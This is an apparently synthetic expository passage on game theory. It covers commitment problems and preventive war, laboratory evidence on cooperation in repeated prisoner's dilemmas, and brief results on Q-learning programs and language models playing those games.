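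If Powell's test is met, war breaks out whichever side makes the offers. With Tingley's numbers, meeting the test requires a discount factor above about 0.61. Between 0.5 and 0.61, war breaks out only because the rising state makes all the offers and would keep the whole surplus for itself.

For very patient states, a sudden shift leads to war when it changes the chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the resource that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth of the resource, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to cause one.

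The speed of the shift matters too, but how fast is too fast depends on how patient the states are. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the resource, the declining state makes the offers, and δ is 0.9. Fighting at once is worth 5.6 to the declining state. If its rival's chance of winning jumps from 30% to 70% in one round, peace is worth at most about 5, so the declining state fights. If the same change takes four rounds, peace can be worth about 6.3, because the declining state can keep more of the resource in the meantime. At δ = 0.99, those few rounds make up only a small share of the total value. Fighting is worth 56 and peace at most about 46, so even the slower shift leads to war.

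This danger comes from a *change* in strength. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that unequal strength can reduce both sides' fear of attack. This holds only if the stronger side isn't about to lose its lead.

### Other sources of sudden shifts

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains two other commitment problems that Fearon described, one of which is the advantage of striking first. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack, which works like a sudden loss of power. No division of the resource satisfies two patient states if war destroys a fifth of it and a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is attacked.

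The other problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a later model of Fearon's, gradual concessions lead to further demands but not to war, because the stronger side takes a little at a time, demanding only as much as the other will concede without fighting. War starts only if a single concession, such as a river crossing or a mountain pass, would abruptly change the military odds.

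Some writers blame certain wars on things that the sides cannot divide, such as a holy site. Powell argues that the real cause is again a commitment problem. The two sides could hold a lottery for the site with the same odds as a war, and both would be better off because neither would have to fight. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

Keeping the peace can also be expensive. A state that eliminates its rival no longer has to pay for weapons to deter it, and that saving is part of its lasting advantage. Powell shows that if both states are very patient and their combined military spending takes a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or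 to some form of dictatorship.

Sometimes the lasting advantage goes to a government rather than to its country. If winning a war makes a ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may prefer a large share of what remains after the war to a smaller share of what peace would bring. The opposition would gain by promising the rulers a generous share in return for peace, but it could break that promise after taking office.

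Powell expects many conflicts to involve uncertainty as well as commitment problems, and does not claim that commitment problems explain every war. But uncertainty alone is an odd explanation for some cases. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

A weakness of the basic model is that the states can do nothing about the shift in power. Tingley cites work by Chadefaux showing that the commitment problem can disappear if states can bargain over the distribution of power itself. For example, a rising state might agree to limit its forces before it becomes dangerous. The other side would need to be able to check the limit, and the rising state must not be able to undo it quickly.

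### A long future makes agreement harder to reach

A lasting advantage can also come from the terms of an agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between states into two phases. The states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can break it. A long future makes the agreement easier to enforce, as the break-even sum shows. But it also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

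Suppose two sides can agree on either of two treaties, one favoring each side. The favored side would get 3.5 points per round and the other 2.5, and each side gets 1 per round until they agree. A side that holds out for one more round instead of accepting the less favorable treaty loses 1.5 points. If the other side then gives in, it gains an extra point in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that gain is worth 9 points, so holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will give in is above about 17%. At δ = 0.99 a chance of just over 1.5% is enough. Below δ = 0.6, holding out is never worthwhile.

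Impatient states could not enforce the treaty, so impatience would not solve the problem of delay. If breaking the treaty brings 5 points once and leads to permanent mutual defection, the side with the worse terms will keep to it only if δ is at least 0.625. A δ that high also gives both sides some reason to delay the treaty.

Fearon concludes that an international institution that makes future dealings more certain can encourage harder bargaining at the start. He suggests this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories based only on enforcement. The two sides may have cared deeply about the future and still failed to agree, because the terms would have bound them for so long.

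### Preventive war in the laboratory

Historical cases can show that shifts in power are dangerous, but they reveal less about why. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. To test the theory, we would also need to know how much the leaders cared about the future, which is very hard to measure. In an experiment, researchers can set the chance of another round.

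Tingley did this with the numbers given above. After each round the game continued with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other, and 36 people played each version. Each person played one game with everyone in their session, then went through all the partners a second time. The model predicts that the declining player will always fight in the first round of the 0.7 version. In the 0.3 version, it predicts that the rising player will offer 0.73 of the resource and the declining player will accept.

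On the first pass, declining players rejected about the same share of first-round offers in both versions, 54% and 55%. On the second pass, they rejected 63% in the version with the longer future and 51% in the other. This difference is in the predicted direction but is only weak evidence (p = 0.08, one-sided test).

Many of the rejections in the 0.3 version also fit the theory, because offers on the second pass averaged only 0.63, well short of 0.73. Offers of at least 0.7 give a fairer comparison. On the second pass, players rejected 61% of these in the version with the longer future and 35% in the other. A longer future therefore led to more fighting once players had some experience, but far less sharply than the model predicts.

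*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) uses a simpler game to see what else affects the decision to fight. The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each and no discounting. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight in either stage ends the game, and the winner takes all 20 tokens. In the basic version, each player pays 5 tokens to fight, and the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

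Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage, and has no reason to offer anything in the second to someone who has already received 10. So the theory predicts war. The researchers ran this version and six variations with 470 students in total, each of whom played 20 games:

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Declining player fought in first stage |
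|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning is 70% | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 71.8% |
| Players can chat before each game | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 games | 11 | War | 37.4% |

In the first five versions, people fought more often where the theory predicts war, but the difference was much smaller than the theory implies. One reason may be the small stakes in the basic version, where a cautious player might prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the declining player fought 46.8% of the time in the basic version, 65.2% when fighting was cheap and only 7.8% when it was expensive. In the later games of the expensive version, first-stage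 fighting almost disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Allowing binding promises helped less than we might expect, partly because the rising players often promised too little. The two offers had to add up to at least 11 tokens to make peace worthwhile for the declining player, but in 42.2% of cases they added up to less. Declining players fought 59.8% of the time after these low offers and 31.8% after higher ones.

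Among the versions where the theory predicts war, chatting reduced fighting the most, even though nothing the players wrote was binding. It seems to have helped them settle on an equal split, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. Players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66.1% of the time in the basic version but 31.2% after a chat.

Keeping the same partner also reduced fighting, whereas a longer future increased it in Tingley's experiment. The two results are compatible because war had different consequences in the two games. In Tingley's game, the winner kept everything for the rest of the relationship and the loser could not respond. In the game Abbink and colleagues used, a war ended only the current game. The same two people then started a new one with their original strength, and a rising player who had just been attacked could respond with a lower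 offer.

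## Whether players follow the threshold: experimental evidence

In the experiments on shifting power, one move changed every later payoff. The plain repeated prisoner's dilemma is easier to test because the payoffs stay the same and the experimenter sets every number in the break-even calculation. People cooperate more when that calculation favours cooperation, but far less consistently than they would if they worked it out.

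### A random end in place of discounting

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, too short for interest or impatience to matter. Experimenters therefore create discounting by ending each repeated game at random. After every round, a die roll or computer draw determines whether the game continues, with a probability the players know. For players who care only about their expected earnings, this continuation probability works exactly like the discount factor.

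Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette. The break-even value for Roth and Murnighan's payoffs was 1/3. In the first round, 19% of their subjects cooperated at a continuation probability of 0.105, 30% at 0.5 and 36% at 0.895. In a similar experiment in 1983, the figures were 18%, 37% and 29%, so cooperation was highest at 0.5 rather than at 0.895, where the expected game was longest. Roth later called the results equivocal.

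The set-up may explain some of this. Subjects played only one repeated game at each probability, so they had little chance to learn. They also didn't know their opponent's strategy, which in 1978 was tit-for-tat, played by an experimenter. The best player won a prize, instead of everyone earning money in proportion to their points.

In 2005 Pedro Dal Bó let people play several repeated games and gain experience. He also ran games with a known number of rounds, equal to the average length of the random ones. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, give his cooperation rates:

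| Average length | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% |

People cooperated four times as often when the continuation probability was 0.75 as when the game lasted a single round. When games had the same average length but a known last round, people cooperated much less than they did with random continuation, so they were responding to more than the number of rounds.

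Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, with break-even values of about 0.45 and 0.54. At a continuation probability of 0.5, steady cooperation is an equilibrium with the first set but not with the second, where players can sustain only turn-taking. Pairs cooperated more with the first set and showed some sign of turn-taking with the second.

Players respond much more to the continuation probability once they have experience, so a test with beginners can make people look almost indifferent to the future. Dal Bó and Fréchette used later experiments to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found if their subjects had played more games. They estimate that raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation only from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, but from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth.

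### Passing the test is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They concentrated on the first round of each repeated game, before anyone had reacted to a partner. The table shows the share of people who cooperated:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
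| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Many sessions ended before the fifteenth game, so the figures for that game come from only 1,030 people. Part of the change after the seventh game may therefore be due to the change in sample.

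The break-even threshold predicts defection much better than it predicts cooperation. Most people learn to defect when cooperation can't be an equilibrium, but only about half cooperate when it can, even after fourteen earlier games. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that these data contradict the assumption, common among economists who study collusion, that firms will cooperate whenever the threshold allows it.

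Risk dominance, which takes account of the fear that the other player will defect, predicts cooperation somewhat better. In games where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a single-round game. But risk dominance still leaves large differences in cooperation unexplained. In two treatments with a continuation probability of 0.875, the risk-dominance threshold was 0.8, so cooperation was risk-dominant, yet only about a third of the subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In a third treatment with the same continuation probability, the threshold was 0.4 and 86% cooperated.

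This suggests measuring how easily a game passes. Dal Bó and Fréchette use the same measure as Embrey and colleagues, the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger player at which grim trigger is worth playing. They call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. A higher value means that cooperation needs more trust. The measure is 50% at the risk-dominance threshold, and they set it to 100% if cooperation can't be an equilibrium. In the running example at δ = 0.9, it is 6% without a bonus, 14% with a bonus of 10, and 65% if the victim also loses those 10 points.

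Cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. In the pooled data, people cooperate more when this required chance is lower, but mostly in games that already pass the risk-dominance test. Among those games, reducing the required chance by 10 percentage points raises first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game by about 11 points. In games where the required chance is above one half, reducing it has no clear effect by then.

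Passing the break-even test makes cooperation possible but not necessarily usual, as the two treatments with the largest gain from defecting show. In both, G was about 2.6 times L, which puts the break-even continuation probability at 0.72, well below the 0.9 and 0.95 used. At 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is at least 22%, and 30% of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game. At 0.95, the required chance is 10%, and 60% cooperated.

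The sucker's payoff, which a player gets by cooperating when the other defects, also affects whether people cooperate, although the break-even formula omits it. In the seventh game, increasing the gain from defecting by L reduces first-round cooperation by about 12 percentage points, and lowering the sucker's payoff by the same amount reduces it by about 8.

### Playing against a known threat

When two people play each other, we can't tell whether someone who defects has miscalculated the payoffs or distrusts the other player. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, ruled out distrust by having people play against a computer program. The subjects knew it followed grim trigger and had to pass a quiz on what this meant. Before each choice, the screen showed what the program would do in that round.

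Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, defecting while the program cooperated 120, mutual defection 30, and cooperating while the program defected 15. The break-even value is therefore 45/90 = 0.5, as in the running example without a bonus. Since players don't have to guess how the program will play, they should always cooperate above 0.5 and always defect below it.

Each person played 24 repeated games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. The first two groups, 100 students supervised over Zoom and 149 online workers, faced probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. After referees asked whether the results would hold in longer games, Duffy and colleagues added a third group of 101 students, who played in a laboratory with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.85.

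| | Students online | Online workers | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in first round, probability 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated in first round, highest probability | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Made the best choice in every round of every game | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Cooperated at least once after having defected | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Never switched from cooperating to defecting within a game | 22% | 31% | 25% |

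People responded strongly to the continuation probability. First-round cooperation among the online students rose by 67 percentage points as this probability increased from 0.1 to 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 47 points over the same range, from 16% to 63%, when experienced people play each other. Part of the weak response in ordinary experiments therefore seems to come from doubts about the other player.

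But cooperation rose gradually, with no jump at 0.5. At a probability of 0.4, where defecting is better, more than half of the first two groups and nearly half of the laboratory group cooperated in the first round. Risk aversion can't explain this, because the gain from defecting is certain and the later rewards are not, so a cautious player would defect too often.

One reason may be that a mistake near the threshold loses few points. At 0.4, defecting throughout earns 140 points on average and cooperating throughout earns 125, so the wrong policy loses 15 points. At 0.7, cooperating earns 250 and defecting 190, so the loss is four times as large. But the size of the loss doesn't explain everything, because the online students made fewer first-round mistakes at 0.1, where the wrong policy loses only 40 points, than at 0.7.

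Cooperating again after defecting is harder to defend. Once a player has defected, the program defects for the rest of the game, so cooperating earns 15 points instead of 30 and brings no later benefit. More than half of the people in each group did this at least once. A few of these choices may have been slips or attempts to check the program, but between a quarter and a third of the people did it in three or more games. About 16% of the online students and 29% of the workers earned less overall than they would have by always cooperating or always defecting.

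Duffy and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of inattention. Each person starts with a rough idea of how rewarding cooperation usually is outside the laboratory, then calculates its value in the actual game with varying precision. People who find the calculation harder rely more on their initial idea. Consistent with this, people who did well on a test of careful reasoning responded more to the continuation probability and earned more. Among those who did worse, people who described themselves as patient cooperated more often, even though patience was irrelevant to a game that would be over in minutes.

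### Guessing the last round

The subjects also sometimes cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently betting that the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues, who had not expected this behavior, call it "end-timing". It is pointless when the continuation probability is constant, because the game is equally likely to end after any round. A player who knew which round was last could collect 75 points in every earlier round and 120 in the last, with no time left for punishment.

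With a constant continuation probability, a game that has lasted ten rounds has the same expected number of rounds left as one that has just begun. If defecting isn't worthwhile in the first round, it isn't worthwhile in the tenth either. Believing that a long game is due to end is a form of the gambler's fallacy, like thinking that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails.

The mistake can greatly reduce a player's score. In one game with a continuation probability of 0.85, a student cooperated for five rounds and then defected, at about the point where an average game would end. The game went on to round 15. From the sixth round on, the student earned 390 points instead of the 750 that steady cooperation would have brought.

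People switched from cooperation to lasting defection more often as they gained experience, though we might expect learning to have the opposite effect. The share of games with such a switch rose from 10% in the first half of the session to 14% in the second among the online students, and from 8% to 12% among the workers. In both groups, the people whose cooperation fell as a game went on were those with better reasoning scores. Short games may have encouraged them, since some people who guessed the end correctly earned more than they would have with the best policy. In the laboratory sessions, where games were longer and more varied, nobody earned more than the best policy would have brought.

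Duffy's subjects defected after several rounds of mutual cooperation with a program that would never defect first, so neither fear of the other player nor temptation as the break-even sum measures it is needed to explain such a defection. When one of two people does the same in another experiment, the reason may be a belief that the relationship is nearly over, rather than fear or a slip.

### Moving in turn

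The program removed all doubt about the other player. Having two people move in turn removes some of it. The second mover never has to risk the sucker's payoff, but the break-even threshold stays the same, so the order of moves should make no difference if only the threshold matters.

Ghidoni and Suetens (2019), in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, compared the two arrangements with 540 people, each of whom played 50 repeated games. Defecting on a cooperator paid 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability 0.5 or 0.75. The table orders the six treatments by how much trust cooperation needs when both players choose at once:

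| Reward and continuation probability | Break-even value | Trust needed with simultaneous moves | Effect of moving in turn on first-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 0.5 | 0.72 | Not an equilibrium | None, close to zero either way |
| 32 and 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | Large increase |
| 40 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 72% | Large increase |
| 48 and 0.5 | 0.08 | 38% | Large increase |
| 40 and 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | Small, not significant |
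| 48 and 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | None, close to 100% either way |

Once players had experience, the large increases were between 35 and 45 percentage points, and they appeared in the games where cooperation is an equilibrium but requires a lot of trust. The order of moves hardly mattered where cooperation was hopeless or already easy.

In the middle of the range, much of the defection in ordinary experiments comes from uncertainty about the other player's move. Gaechter and colleagues found no significant effect of risk in single rounds, but a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round, even with someone they trust. Trust does give them a reason to cooperate in a repeated game that passes the break-even test.

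Temptation still accounts for some of the defection. A second mover who has just seen the first cooperate only has to weigh the gain from defecting this round against the later losses, and in all but one of the treatments this comparison favours cooperating. Yet in two of those treatments (a reward of 40 with a probability of 0.5, and 32 with 0.75), only 78% of second movers cooperated in reply, even in the last twenty games. In the one treatment where defecting would have earned them more, 44% cooperated.

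That second figure calls for caution because first movers in that treatment cooperated only about a tenth of the time and a few people made most of the cooperative replies. Ghidoni and Suetens take the figure as a sign that some people like to return cooperation even when it costs them money. Others seem to defect almost regardless of the payoffs. A threshold calculated from money alone can't distinguish these people from those who have made a mistake.

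### Larger groups

Trust is harder to establish in a group, where one defector may be enough to end cooperation. Groups also often have a higher break-even value, because a defector can take advantage of more people at once, so simply comparing small and large groups would mix the two effects. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the break-even value fixed by making each player's payoff depend on the *share* of the others who cooperated. A lone defector therefore gained exactly as much in a group of nine as in a pair.

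People played in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at random after 60 seconds on average. Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% of the time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session. Larger groups didn't, and their members seldom, if ever, all cooperated at the same time.

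Group size matters even when the threshold doesn't change. If each tenth of a second is treated as a round, as it was in the software, the continuation probability is about 0.998. Because the game is so likely to continue, a pair needs only a 0.2% chance that the other person plays grim trigger. In the simplest version of the game, a group of nine also needs only a 0.2% chance that all eight others play it. But if those eight choose independently, each must be about 45% likely to play grim trigger for the chance that all of them do to reach 0.2%.

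By this measure, cooperation is still risk-dominant in every group, though only barely in the largest. But nobody can react within a tenth of a second. If we allow a full second, the required chance for each person in a group of nine rises to about 60% and cooperation is no longer risk-dominant, which makes the results for the largest groups less surprising.

Group members also saw how many of the others were cooperating but not who had defected. Like firms that see only the market price, they could punish a defector only by hurting the whole group.

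Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some people choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. This strongly reduced cooperation, even though people could have used it to build up trust in small steps. The researchers suggest that small reductions provoked further ones, until little cooperation was left.

### Learning algorithms and language models

Computer programs that learn by trial and error also cooperate more when the future counts for more, but many need a larger margin above the threshold than people do. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learning, a method in which a program learns to estimate the long-run payoff of each move in each situation. They used the payoffs from Ghidoni and Suetens's experiment. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, far above the break-even value of 0.4, people cooperated about 60%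 of the time and the programs less than 1%. Across all treatments, the standard programs cooperated at most 60% of the time, while people reached 90%. Programs that experimented much more during training cooperated a few percentage points more than people, but only with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of at least 40.

Language models vary more. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered two small models in tournaments with the running example's payoffs. As the chance that the game would end after each round rose from 10% to 25% and then 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 77% and then 2%. GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% and then 96%, so it cooperated most when defecting made most sense. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also responded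 little or not at all to the continuation probability. Some newer models' reasoning does include the discount factor. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where models could gossip about each other, the reasoning of one version of DeepSeek, given a discount factor of 0.99, compared an immediate gain of 1 point with later losses of 5 per round.

### The untested one-time bonus

None of the treatments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data includes a first-mover bonus, because they chose only experiments in which the payoffs stay the same in every round. Researchers varied the temptation, the other payoffs or the continuation probability instead. Against a player who is sure to use grim trigger, a bonus B has the same effect as an equal increase in the temptation T, because T and B enter the sum only as T + B, but the effects may differ against real people.

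The gains in these experiments were also fairly small. The largest was about 2.6 times L, which corresponds to a bonus of just over 3 in the running example. At δ = 0.9, cooperation in that example can be sustained with a bonus of 16, for which G is nine times L. The pooled data are not evidence about gains of that size, and extending the estimates that far would assume that people treat one very large gain the same way as several moderate ones.

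People who play each other also forgive more than grim trigger allows. Tit-for-tat is among the most common strategies in these experiments, and in the running example a bonus of only 0.7 makes it worthwhile to defect once against a tit-for-tat player. Players may also find it easier to return to cooperation after someone has taken a one-off bonus than if a higher T kept rewarding defection, which gives them less reason to resist the bonus.

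A bonus may also make people defect earlier. Someone who plans to defect near the end of a game can wait if T is available in every round, but a bonus goes only to the first defector. Players who try to guess the last round could then each try to defect just before the other. Play against Duffy's program could not show this, because the program never defected first.

We also know less about impatience than about the risk that a relationship will end. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention one experiment, by Feinberg and Husted in 1993, that shrank later payoffs as well as ending the game at random. Less discounting led to more cooperation, but the effect was not large. A firm whose discount factor comes from an interest rate has no last round to guess, so players' attempts to guess the last round may be partly a product of the laboratory method.

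A one-time bonus would be easy to add to Duffy's design. The program would still play grim trigger, and the person would get a fixed number of extra points for the first defection only. With the design's payoffs, cooperating remains the better choice up to a bonus of 60 points at a continuation probability of 0.7, and up to 210 points at 0.85. Raising the bonus from game to game would show how close to these limits people keep cooperating. A second version with human partners would show how much smaller a bonus is enough to end cooperation when each player also has to worry that the other will take it first.
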